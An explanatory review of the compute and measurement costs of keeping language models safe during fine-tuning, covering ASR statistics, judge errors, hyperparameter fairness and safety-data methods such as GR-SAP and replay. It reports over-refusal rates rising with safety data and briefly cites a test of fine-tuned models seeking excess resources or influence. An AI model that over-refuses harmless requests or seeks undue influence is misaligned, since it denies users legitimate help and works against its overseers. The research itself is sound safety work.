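Few organisations publish how much compute they used on runs they didn't release. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) does so for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. Development took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 82.2%. This includes hyperparameter searches, failed runs, trials of different data mixtures, and ablations (runs that change or remove one component to see what it contributes).

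| Stage | GPU-hours, final runs | GPU-hours, all runs | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,284,762 | 4,074,452 | 68.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,293 | 299,635 | 92.9% |
| Preference optimization (DPO) | 1,947 | 67,269 | 97.1% |
| All stages, including others | 1,485,329 | 8,335,040 | 82.2% |

At the preference-optimization stage, development took about 34 GPU-hours for each GPU-hour in a final run. The totals exclude another 4.9 million GPU-hours that the team used to generate training data on a different type of chip. Morrison and colleagues also cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final runs make up only 10–23% of research and development computing at three major AI companies.

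Final training took an even smaller share of the computing for Moshi, a 7-billion-parameter speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, used Kyutai's logs and found that the share was less than 4%. Designing the model and tuning its settings took 71%, and debugging and failed runs almost 14%. Ablations and safety analyses took another 11%, mostly after the final model existed.

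Two papers with the same lead author state an earlier figure of 50% differently. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reported that development had about 50% of the environmental impact *of training*. Development used 459 megawatt-hours of electricity and the final runs used 913, so development accounted for about a third of the total. López-Rauhut and colleagues also read the 2025 result as two-thirds final training. The 2026 paper restates the figure as about 50% *of total compute* and describes the rise to 82.2% as an increase of roughly 65%. On the original numbers, the share grew about two and a half times. The switch from electricity to GPU-hours explains little of the difference, since development took 80.9% of the GPU energy for Olmo 3.

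None of these shares applies directly to someone adapting a finished model, because a laboratory has to develop its training recipe, while a later user can often start from a published one. The Moshi project illustrates the possible savings. The final fine-tuning run of its main model used 2.0% of the compute for that phase, so the whole phase took about 50 times the compute of the final run. For a second module, a variant that reused most of the main model's design, the final run's share was 8.2%, and the total was about 12 times the final run. An ordinary text model, the most conventional part of the project, needed about 6.5 times the compute of its final run. López-Rauhut and colleagues warn against applying their numbers to other projects.

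Laboratories also run most of these experiments to make a more capable model, so only part of their cost would count toward alignment. A high percentage can also represent a small amount of computing. Olmo 3's whole preference-optimization stage, including discarded runs, took 0.8% of the model's GPU-hours.

A small developer's development share can be just as high as a laboratory's. If all runs are the same length and the developer releases one model out of K, the development share is 1 − 1/K. That is 96% for 24 runs, even if each run costs only a few dollars. Estimating K for the project is therefore more useful than borrowing a laboratory's percentage.

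### How tuning can reverse a comparison

Unequal tuning can also make one method look better than another when there is little difference between them. Researchers have published many variants of LoRA, often reporting large gains over plain LoRA. Lee and colleagues examined 64 papers on these variants and found that 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate. Only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together.

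They then retested nine variants against plain LoRA, searching up to 16 learning rates for each method. On a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other. Across the larger study of models with up to 13 billion parameters, the best scores generally differed by 1–2 points. The best learning rates varied much more. On the smallest model, PiSSA, a variant that starts its matrices from the strongest components of the original weights, needed a rate about a tenth of plain LoRA's.

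Their results for a 1-billion-parameter model show how misleading it can be to test at a single learning rate. The scores are percentages on mathematics tests, averaged over three runs with a batch size of 64.

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.0006 | 20.5 | 19.1 |
| 0.0011 | 19.8 | 15.5 |

A paper that used a learning rate of 0.0002 for both methods would report a gain of about 3 points for PiSSA, and one that used 0.0011 would report a loss of about 4 points. When each method uses its own best learning rate, the difference is 0.2 points.

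*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from more than 3,000 experiments with 20 variants. Plain LoRA with well-chosen settings matched or beat most of them, and the learning rate mattered more than any other setting. LoRA-One, which Lee and colleagues mention but didn't test, may be an exception. Its inventors reported a gain of about 2% after a thorough search of learning rates.

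Both studies compared how well the methods learn tasks, so they don't show that the variants are equally safe. Lee and colleagues note that some variants may better prevent forgetting, which could matter for alignment. But the reason for the different learning rates probably applies to retention methods too. The best rate tends to fall as the loss becomes more sharply curved, and PiSSA starts from a point with about ten times the curvature of plain LoRA. A penalty for moving away from the reference model also adds curvature, so testing it at the learning rate that suits plain fine-tuning may make it look worse than it is. The opposite error is just as possible, since plain fine-tuning at too high a rate loses more safety than necessary and makes any protective method look good by comparison.

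### How safety papers tune the methods they compare

In recent safety papers, researchers often tune their own method more carefully than its competitors. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) compared their method with seven others on three models and three tasks, and half of the fine-tuning examples in the main tests were harmful. They searched for settings for their own method, but where possible they copied the settings specific to each of the other methods from its original paper.

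Two of the older methods, Vaccine and Booster, are applied during safety training to try to make a model's alignment more resistant to later fine-tuning. After Qwen-3.5-4B was fine-tuned to classify film reviews, it answered 54.6% of harmful prompts unsafely with no protection, 68.8% with Vaccine and 66.5% with Booster, so both methods seemed to make it less safe. On Llama-3.1-8B, both did slightly better than no protection, with unsafe answers to 85.1% of harmful prompts for Vaccine and 89.4% for Booster, against 91.0%.

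Entesari and Fazlyab conclude that such methods move harm around instead of controlling it when much of the data is harmful. That may be right, but the methods could also have failed on one model and helped a little on another because their settings were chosen for older models. Telling the two explanations apart would require a new hyperparameter search for Vaccine and Booster on the Qwen model.

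Copying hyperparameters also limits the comparison to one point on each method's trade-off between safety and usefulness. On school mathematics with the same Qwen model, a penalty method called AsFT gave 34.8% unsafe answers and solved 13.8% of the problems, while Entesari and Fazlyab's method gave 36.0% unsafe answers and solved 26.7%. Entesari and Fazlyab treat AsFT's low harm as a sign that the model failed to learn. But they set AsFT's penalty weight to 1, and a smaller weight might have let the model learn more for a small loss of safety. Without results at several weights, it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from the method.

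Copying settings can reasonably be defended because many developers will do the same, so the results show what they can expect from a single run without a search. For a fair comparison, the new method's settings would also have to come from earlier work on other models and tasks. Entesari and Fazlyab used one configuration for all nine combinations in their main tests, which is some evidence that their settings transfer.

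An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, report a short search for the penalty weight of their own method:

| Penalty weight | ASR | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.4% | 36.5% |
| 0.01 | 14.1% | 37.8% |
| 0.001 | 14.3% | 38.5% |

All the experiments used a weight of 0.001. Changing the weight a hundredfold moved ASR by less than a point and the mathematics score by 2 points, so a developer could probably use the published value without much risk. However, this evidence comes from one model. The smallest weight tested also gave the best mathematics score, so an even smaller one might have done better.

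The method also requires choices beyond its single penalty weight. It needs a second reference model that the developer has deliberately made unsafe. An and colleagues ran separate tests of how to train that model and how to warm up the training. Anyone adapting the method to a new model may have to revisit those choices, and each attempt adds to K.

Six of the seven older methods in Entesari and Fazlyab's comparison involve training. Tuning them properly, by trying eight settings for each on all nine combinations of model and task, would take 432 runs with one seed each. A compromise is to try eight settings per method on a single combination, varying the learning rate and the method's main strength setting, and keep the best values for the other eight combinations. This tuning takes 48 runs, and results on the other combinations then show how well the settings transfer.

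## The cost of measuring safety

A developer who trains K models while searching for good settings has to test most of them for safety, and each test adds E to the total cost. One test of a chat model usually takes little computing. The expense comes from repeating tests, since one small test often can't distinguish a safe setting from a slightly less safe one, and from checking automatic judges, which make mistakes.

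### One evaluation, step by step

An evaluation starts with a set of harmful prompts. The public sets are fairly small. AdvBench has 520 prompts, SORRY-Bench has 440 and HarmBench has 400. The fine-tuned model answers each prompt at a set sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely word.

A judge then labels every answer. The simplest judge searches for refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counts every other answer as unsafe. This takes almost no compute, but it counts rambling or useless answers as successful attacks. The second option is a classifier, a model trained to detect harmful content, such as Meta's Llama Guard. The third is a general-purpose language model that judges answers against written criteria. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the attack success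 rate (ASR) changed with the scoring method. It recommends that researchers state exactly what they count as a success, since an answer that isn't a refusal may still be no help to an attacker.

Small judging errors matter a lot when ASR is low. Suppose a judge catches every unsafe answer but also flags 2% of the safe ones. A model with a true ASR of 3% would then have a measured ASR of 4.9%.

The developer also needs to measure over-refusal, using harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. XSTest, a common choice, has 250 such prompts. The last step is the usual task test, which is already included in T.

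A rough calculation gives the size of E. Suppose the test has 1,840 harmful prompts and the answers average 250 tokens. A GPU that produces 2,500 tokens a second would generate all 460,000 tokens in about three minutes. At $2.50 an hour, the H100 price assumed in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), that costs about 13 cents, and a judge model of similar size might cost about as much again. Models that reason before answering can write far more. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) allowed up to 8,000 tokens per reply. If every reply were that long, generating the answers would take about 100 minutes and cost about $4.

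Human review is much more expensive. Checking the judge by reading 100 answers at a minute each costs $83 to $250 at the hourly rates METR paid its developers. Model prices, at least, should keep falling. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) reports that running a model at a fixed level of performance gets 9 to 900 times cheaper each year.

### How many prompts it takes to tell 5% from 3%

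If a model's true ASR is p, the ASR measured on N independent prompts has a standard error of

√(p(1−p)/N)

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured value and the true one. With 440 prompts and a true ASR of 5%, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, so the measured ASR will usually fall between 3% and 7%.

Comparing two models is harder, because both measurements contain error. The number of prompts needed for each model is

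N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 5% and 3%, this comes to 7.84 × 0.0766 / 0.0004, or about 1,500 prompts per model. Smaller tests usually miss the difference:

| Prompts per model | Standard error at an ASR of 5% | Chance of detecting 5% against 3% |
|---|---|---|
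| 200 | 1.5 points | 17% |
| 440 | 1.0 points | 33% |
| 1,500 | 0.6 points | 80% |
| 1,840 | 0.5 points | 87% |

Most published safety tests are small. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the typical size in safety research as 100 to 500 examples, and calculates that 200 examples can reliably detect only differences of about 14 percentage points when the attack success rate (ASR) is near 50%. Very safe models need the largest tests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that distinguishing an ASR of 1% from one of 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per model, and that HarmBench would detect that difference only 19% of the time.

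Checking that one model's attack success rate (ASR) is below a fixed ceiling takes fewer prompts than comparing two models, so a developer who only has to meet a standard can spend less than a researcher who wants to rank methods. If the ceiling is 5% and the model's true ASR is 3%, the developer needs about 630 prompts to have an 80% chance of showing that the model is below the ceiling, with a 5% risk of passing a model whose ASR is exactly 5%.

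Using the same prompts for both models also reduces the number of prompts needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the two models prompt by prompt, which removes much of the error that comes from some prompts being harder than others. Suppose both models fail on the same 2% of the prompts, only the first fails on another 3%, and only the second fails on another 1%. The ASRs are still 5% and 3%, but about 780 prompts are now enough. The only extra step is to keep the answers and labels from each test.

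Similar prompts increase the number required, because ten rewordings of one question provide less information than ten different questions. Kaur uses a standard correction that multiplies the required number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the requirement rises from 1,500 prompts to 2,850. The Python library *evalci* (2026) applies long-established statistical methods to language-model tests, so developers don't have to program these calculations themselves.

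### Why more prompts don't remove every error

For a setting tested with several training seeds on the same prompts, the error in the average ASR has three parts:

variance ≈ a/N + b/(N·r·s) + c/s

In this formula, a measures how much the prompts differ in difficulty, b how much repeated answers to one prompt differ, and c how much the true ASR differs between models trained with different seeds. N is the number of prompts, r the number of answers each model gives to each prompt, and s the number of training seeds. Miller derives the first two terms for a single model. Both shrink towards zero as N grows, but c/s doesn't change. If ASR varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two settings with one seed each has a standard error of at least 2.8 points, however many prompts are used.

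Someone choosing between two retention methods needs to know how they perform across seeds. To release a particular checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights), it is enough to know how safe that checkpoint is, so the whole budget can go to testing it.

Fraser and colleagues measured both kinds of variation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, with five seeds for each pairing, and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs (passes through the data), for a total of 100 checkpoints. Training Llama on its own answers added another 50. They ran SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts 432 times, which produced about 190,000 answers.

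The gap between 73% and 82% mentioned earlier appeared when Llama was trained on Dolly for four epochs and sampled at temperature 0.7. If five models were equally safe, with an ASR in that range, random error in a test of 440 prompts would spread their scores over at most 5 points on average. The seeds therefore probably contributed to the gap, though some of it may be luck, because it was the most extreme of many results. Scores also varied when the team tested the same model five times, more so for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

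Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average share of harmful answers for every version of Llama and had no discernible effect on Mistral. The ranges across seeds overlapped heavily, so a team that had trained only one Llama model might have concluded that temperature made no difference, or that a higher temperature was safer.

Temperature causes two problems: it adds random variation between answers, and it can change the model's true ASR. The random variation averages out over enough prompts, but more prompts at one temperature don't show the ASR at another. A thousand more prompts at temperature 0 give a better estimate of behaviour at temperature 0, while customers may be using the model at 0.7. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. A model that answers a harmful prompt unsafely in 40% of attempts might refuse it every time at temperature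 0, so testing only at that setting would miss the risk. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing across all the sampling settings that users can choose, which multiplies E by the number of settings.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often a model's answer to the same prompt changes. Four models each answered 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures with five sampling seeds, giving 70,080 answers. These seeds control the choice of words, not the training. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received different labels in different attempts. Even at temperature 0, 5% to 12% did, which Larsen attributes to small differences in GPU arithmetic and to noise in the judge. Labels changed far more often for requests for copyrighted text than for any other kind, so part of the instability concerns requests that many people would not call dangerous.

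Larsen recommends running each prompt several times at higher temperatures. This is a reasonable way to find prompts that a model handles unreliably, but adding prompts is usually better for estimating an overall ASR. In one of Miller's examples, sampling a second answer to every prompt cuts the variance by a third, while using twice as many prompts with one answer each cuts it in half. Repeated answers become useful once the developer runs out of suitable new prompts.

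Turning reasoning on or off can also change the result. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, 75% of it subtly harmful, and tested whether the model would seek more resources or influence than its task needed. With reasoning on, the share of aligned answers was 1.2 points lower than for a version trained only on correct advice, well within the noise. With reasoning off, it was 30.4 points lower. This data was deliberately harmful, so the gap should be smaller after training on clean support logs. But operators often switch reasoning off to save money, so a developer who allows both modes has to pay to test both.

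Commercial fine-tuning services add fees and usage restrictions. Training GPT-4o-mini cost Fraser and colleagues $17.42 per model on Alpaca and $37.95 on Dolly, and they repeated the training with different seeds only on Alpaca, the cheaper dataset. Halfway through the experiments, OpenAI flagged their account for generating political campaign material, almost certainly because ten SORRY-Bench prompts ask for it, and they had to leave those prompts out.

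### Testing 800 checkpoints

Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four models on five datasets with four LoRA settings, for a total of 80 runs. They tested the model after each of the five epochs in a run, which makes 400 checkpoints. Each checkpoint answered 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources, giving 736,000 answers. Repeating the whole grid with SafeLoRA, a retention method that adjusts the adapter after training, brings the totals to 800 checkpoints and 1,472,000 answers. Testing the four tasks with checkable answers adds about 385,000 answers for each method.

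At 13 cents per checkpoint, writing the answers to the harmful prompts would cost only about $100. Interpreting them was the difficult part.

ARC, a set of school science questions, trains a model to reply with a single letter, and BoolQ trains it to reply "True" or "False". Models trained on these datasets often replied to harmful prompts in the same way. One answered "FALSE" to a request for help with hiding evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard labelled the reply unsafe. After training on ARC, the most accurate Qwen-3-8B checkpoint had a measured harm rate of 35.8%, up from 6.8%, but much of that rise is probably due to Llama Guard mislabelling such replies.

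Kaplan argues that a judge's errors matter little when the same judge scores a model before and after a change, because constant errors cancel out. ARC and BoolQ are a clear exception, since fine-tuning on them changed the form of the answers and, with it, the judge's error rate. The same problem can make a retention method look more effective than it is. SafeLoRA kept some models writing normal sentences after training on ARC and BoolQ, so part of its measured gain in safety may be a gain in coherence. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, alongside every safety score. High values can reveal broken answers. Calculating perplexity takes little compute, though a developer would still need to read a sample of the answers.

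The choice of judge affected the results even when the answers were coherent. For models trained on Alpaca, the team compared Llama Guard, which detects harmful content, with SORRY-Bench's classifier, which detects compliance with the request. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, because a model can respond to a harmful request with something harmless. For Llama-3.2-1B, harmfulness sometimes fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose.

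The choice of prompts could reverse a conclusion too. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was much safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on 500 prompts from BeaverTails. Results also depended on when training stopped, because harm generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell. A team that stopped after one epoch would report a larger loss of safety than a team that trained for five. The final checkpoints usually had the best task scores, so a developer would be most likely to release those.

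### How the chosen checkpoint changes the alignment tax

Four settings and five epochs give 20 checkpoints for each combination of model, dataset and method. Vishnubhotla and colleagues reported the most accurate checkpoint for plain LoRA, and both the safest and the most accurate for SafeLoRA. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B on Science10k (science questions with worked reasoning) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

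| Checkpoint | Science10k accuracy | Science10k harm | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.1% | 5.1% | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| LoRA, most accurate | 74.1% | 3.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, safest | 67.7% | 3.3% | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 69.9% | 6.7% | 67.8% | 3.2% |

On Science10k, SafeLoRA's performance tax is 6.3 points if the developer takes the safest checkpoint and 4.1 points if the developer takes the most accurate. Neither looks like a good purchase. The safest checkpoint lowers harm by 0.3 points compared with plain LoRA, while the standard error of that difference is about 0.6 points. The most accurate checkpoint is less accurate than plain LoRA and also nearly twice as harmful. (The paper's text mentions losses of nearly 10% and 8% on this dataset, but those figures match Llama-3.2-1B.)

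On GSM8K, the verdict on SafeLoRA depends on the choice of checkpoint. Its most accurate checkpoint more than halves harm and loses only 0.7 points of accuracy. Its safest checkpoint loses 18.7 points, nearly all the benefit of fine-tuning, and the further fall in harm is within the margin of error. A paper could honestly report either 0.7 or 18.7 points as the tax.

The comparison also favours SafeLoRA slightly on safety. The lowest of 20 noisy measurements usually underestimates the true rate. If all 20 checkpoints had a true harm rate of 3.6%, the best would score about 2.8% on average by chance. There is no row for the safest plain LoRA checkpoint, which would have had the same advantage. The tests also don't measure over-refusal, because the team used only the unsafe prompts from XSTest. It would be fairer to choose both methods' checkpoints under the same ASR ceiling and retest them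 on new prompts.

### Cheaper tests and what they can miss

Many questions in a large benchmark are redundant, and researchers have found ways to remove most of them. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes work on HELM, a broad collection of language-model tests, that reduced compute by a factor of 100 to 200 and left the ranking of models almost unchanged. This approach works for static benchmarks, in which a model answers each question once.

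Tests of agents can be shrunk much less, by a factor of about 2 to 3.5, because every task is a long series of actions and the result varies between attempts. They also cost much more to begin with. Running nine models on nine benchmarks once for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000, or nearly $500 for each combination. Running everything eight times would cost $320,000. Repeated runs can give a very different result. In one customer-service test, an agent succeeded on 60% of tasks in a single run but on only 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. Evaluating a fine-tuned agent may therefore cost far more than training it, while evaluating a chat model may cost only cents.

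Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied compression to six safety benchmarks. Their method comes from school testing and gives each prompt a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. A model with safety level θ then answers safely with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

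The test picks the prompts that give the most information about θ, which are those with high discrimination that the model is about equally likely to handle safely or unsafely. Using 17 of HarmBench's 400 prompts, the method ranked held-out models nearly correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Choosing 17 prompts at random did just as well (0.92), which suggests that the models differed enough in safety for almost any small test to rank them.

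A subset that preserves rankings may not detect a small loss of safety. With 17 prompts, a single unsafe answer gives an ASR of 5.9%. On a random set of that size, a model with a true ASR of 5% would have a 42% chance of giving no unsafe answers, and a model at 3% would have a 60% chance. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat et al., 2025) predicted scores on a general leaderboard from 0.25% of its questions with an average error of 3.2%. That error is impressively low for comparing very different models, but it is larger than the 2-point loss in question. Milder compression is safer. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) removed 64% to 82% of prompts and kept the rank correlation at 0.97 to 0.98, while more aggressive cuts lowered it to between 0.67 and 0.81.

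Well-chosen prompts could still reduce the number needed. Under Spagliardi and colleagues' formula, and assuming equal discrimination, a fall in θ that raises ASR from 3% to 5% on ordinary prompts would raise it from 50% to 63% on prompts that the original model handles safely half the time. Detecting the larger rise takes about 225 prompts per model, instead of 1,500 for the smaller one. Such prompts are hard to find, though, because a well-aligned model may not have 225 of them.

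The calculation also assumes that fine-tuning weakens safety evenly, but Kaplan found that the damage was concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour. In a preliminary run, an overall score across seven kinds didn't move. Spagliardi and colleagues chose their prompts by comparing many different models, and they warn that the difficulty and discrimination values apply only to the models used to estimate them. Their method would drop a prompt that every released model refuses, because it doesn't help rank those models, but a fine-tuned model might fail on that prompt. Spagliardi and colleagues also consider the method inefficient for a single evaluation, since estimating the values takes results from many models.

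Small tests are more useful for rejecting bad settings early. About 140 prompts are enough to tell an ASR of 5% from one of 15%. A developer with 24 models could test each on 200 random prompts, then run the full 1,840 on the best three. That takes 10,320 answers instead of 44,160, or 77% fewer. The final three still get a test large enough to detect a 2-point difference most of the time.

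## Data-based methods: adding or selecting training examples

Most data-based methods don't change the training program, so their main cost is D, preparing safety data. They can also lengthen each run, and they usually add a setting to tune, such as the share of safety examples in the training mix.

### Mixing in safety examples

Much of the later work on mixing refusals into the task data builds on *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023). According to the summary in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), that paper found that a training set with about 5% refusals was often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts.

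Adding 500 safety examples to 5,000 task examples of similar length makes every run about 10% longer (m = 1.1). A developer can instead replace some task examples with safety examples, which keeps the run the same length but leaves less data for learning the task.

Finding good safety examples is harder. Laboratories rarely release their own alignment data, so developers turn to public collections, some of which make a model less safe. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on seven tasks, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. The average ASR was 20.2% without safety data. It fell to 7.5% with random examples from Aegis and rose to 59.2% with random examples from BeaverTails. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) also found that BeaverTails made Llama-3-8B much less safe, even after removing every answer labelled unsafe.

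A likely reason is that many of the answers labelled safe aren't refusals. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to rewrite unsafe answers to harmful BeaverTails questions as refusals. Training on these refusals gave a lower ASR than training on the answers labelled safe, whatever the number of examples. Writing about 3,000 refusals cost $0.70 and took five hours, so the fix is cheap for a developer who knows the data has a problem.

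### Having the model write its own safety data

Fang and colleagues avoid public collections by getting safety data from the model itself. Their method, GR-SAP, has four steps:

1. A prompt tells the model that it once refused a request on some subject, such as cybercrime, and asks it to repeat the request. The prompt also supplies the first words of the reply, and the model carries on by inventing a harmful request. Doing this 512 times for each of 38 subjects gives about 19,500 requests.
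2. Filters remove near-duplicates, requests that have drifted off the subject, and text that is unusually predictable or garbled.
3. The model answers the remaining requests, and a classifier called WildGuard flags the unsafe answers, typically less than 10% of the total. The model then writes a refusal to replace each one.
4. The finished examples take the place of 10% of the task data. Where there are enough of them, the rewritten refusals make up half of this share.

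Generating and filtering the data takes about 13 minutes on one H100, which costs 54 cents at $2.50 an hour. Developers can reuse the data for every task on which they fine-tune the same model, but they have to generate new data for a different model.

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five tasks, three times each. The table gives the average share of harmful answers on four safety tests.

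| Model | Before fine-tuning | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 31.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4% | 16.4% | 11.8% | 42.2% | 10.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.3% | 45.5% | 12.8% | 43.4% | 13.7% |

The method left all four models safer than they were before fine-tuning. Aegis, which is free, did about as well on Qwen and Mistral but made OLMo less safe.

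Fang and colleagues explain the result by arguing that the generated data is a good stand-in for the laboratory's own. Using the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, they split the gap between the two datasets into two parts:

KL(original data ‖ generated data) = KL(original requests ‖ generated requests) + average KL(original answers ‖ the model's answers)

They expect both parts to be small, because alignment trained the model to imitate the original answers. They checked this claim on OLMo, the only one of the four models with public alignment data. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the generated requests scored 0.46 and the answers 0.65, compared with averages of 0.29 and 0.24 for three public collections. The generated data was therefore closer to the original than the public collections were, though still some way from identical.

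For Llama, the rewritten refusals seem to matter far more than this resemblance. Its raw generated data lowered harmful answers only from 6.3% to 5.9%. Filtering the requests and discarding the unsafe answers lowered the rate to 5.0%, while rewriting those answers as refusals instead lowered it to 0.6%. WildGuard both selected the answers to rewrite and scored the finished models, which may make the method look slightly better than it is, but any judge would count a plain refusal as safe.

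The rewriting could also cause over-refusal, which Fang and colleagues didn't measure. Their example of an unsafe answer is Llama complying with a request to describe a murder scene for a crime novel. A publisher that trained its model to refuse such requests would have a worse product. Task accuracy mostly fell by less than a point, except with Mistral, which lost 9 points on one task and 4 on another, though its results varied widely between runs.

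More safety data didn't always help. When its share rose from 10% to 30%, Llama's harmful answers on one test rose from 0.9% to 8.1% after mathematics training. Fang and colleagues attribute this to noise from the additional data. The rewritten refusals may instead have run out, since filling half of a 30% share takes more than 1,000 of them. Developers therefore still need to search for a suitable share rather than just choose a large one.

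### Choosing which safety examples to add

Pham and colleagues sorted Bianchi and colleagues' pool of 2,483 safety examples into four types: refusals of harmful requests, safe but cooperative answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and ordinary helpful answers. When they added 50 examples of one type at a time, refusals of harmful requests improved safety most. Their behaviour-aware sampling therefore uses only those refusals and draws equally from each category of harm.

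The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on SALAD-Bench, a large safety test, after adding different numbers of examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions. With no added examples, the ASR was about 58%.

| Safety examples added | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.7% | 38.7% | 27.4% | 14.4% | 8.7% | 7.1% |
| Behaviour-aware | 46.9% | 31.4% | 20.4% | 11.9% | 7.8% | 6.3% |

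Selecting examples improved safety at every dataset size, but adding more examples helped more. The model was safer with 250 random examples than with 150 selected ones, and another 100 examples add only 0.5% to the training data, so saving compute is a weak reason to select. A better reason is to limit over-refusal, since Pham and colleagues found that refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose noticeably as they added examples, while the gains in safety shrank. (Their abstract mentions a 41% reduction in harm from 0.05% more data, but that reduction matches their result for 100 examples, which is 0.5%.) The main model seems to have been the base version of Llama 2, without safety training, so these results are partly about teaching safety for the first time.

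Zhang and colleagues choose examples according to what the particular model is missing. They first record the model's internal activations for 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers, and average each group to get a refusal centre and a compliance centre. Any other answer, with activations h, then gets the score

s = cos(h, refusal centre) − cos(h, compliance centre)

averaged over all layers, where cos measures how closely two directions agree. For each candidate, the method subtracts the score of the model's own answer from the score of the safe answer in the dataset. It keeps the examples with the largest gaps, which are mostly requests that the model would currently answer. This fits Fang and colleagues' finding that corrected mistakes were the most useful part of their data.

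With 1% safety data from BeaverTails, this selection reduced Llama's average ASR to 13.7%, compared with 27.9% for behaviour-aware sampling. With the same proportion of data from Aegis, the two methods gave 4.3% and 6.0%. But random examples from Aegis gave 7.5%, which was better than the most careful selection from BeaverTails. Random Aegis examples were also better for Mistral, while for Qwen the two were close. A developer should probably try a second dataset before building a selection system.

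The selection also needs a scoring pass, in which the model answers every candidate request. BeaverTails has about 334,000 question-answer pairs. At 250 tokens per answer and 2,500 tokens a second, answering them all would take nine hours and cost $23, while answering a random sample of 10,000 would take 17 minutes. The scores depend on the model's answers, so each new model needs another pass.

### Replay and over-refusal

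Adding stored safety examples at each round of fine-tuning is known as replay. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated two things that replay can do: teach the model the stored answers, and hold it close to the original model. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with LoRA on Python code, German summaries and science questions, one after another, with 5,000 examples each. To each task they added the same 500 stored examples, made up of 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests that look like attacks, with helpful answers. The loss was

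L = task loss + β × (loss on the stored answers) + α × (squared difference from the original model's scores)

The last term, distillation, compares the two models' raw scores for every possible next token in the stored answers. Setting α and β each to 0 or 1 gave four versions of the training. The table shows averages over three task orders. OR-Bench-hard is a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse.

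| Model and training | ASR | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Stored answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Stored answers | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
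| Distillation | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

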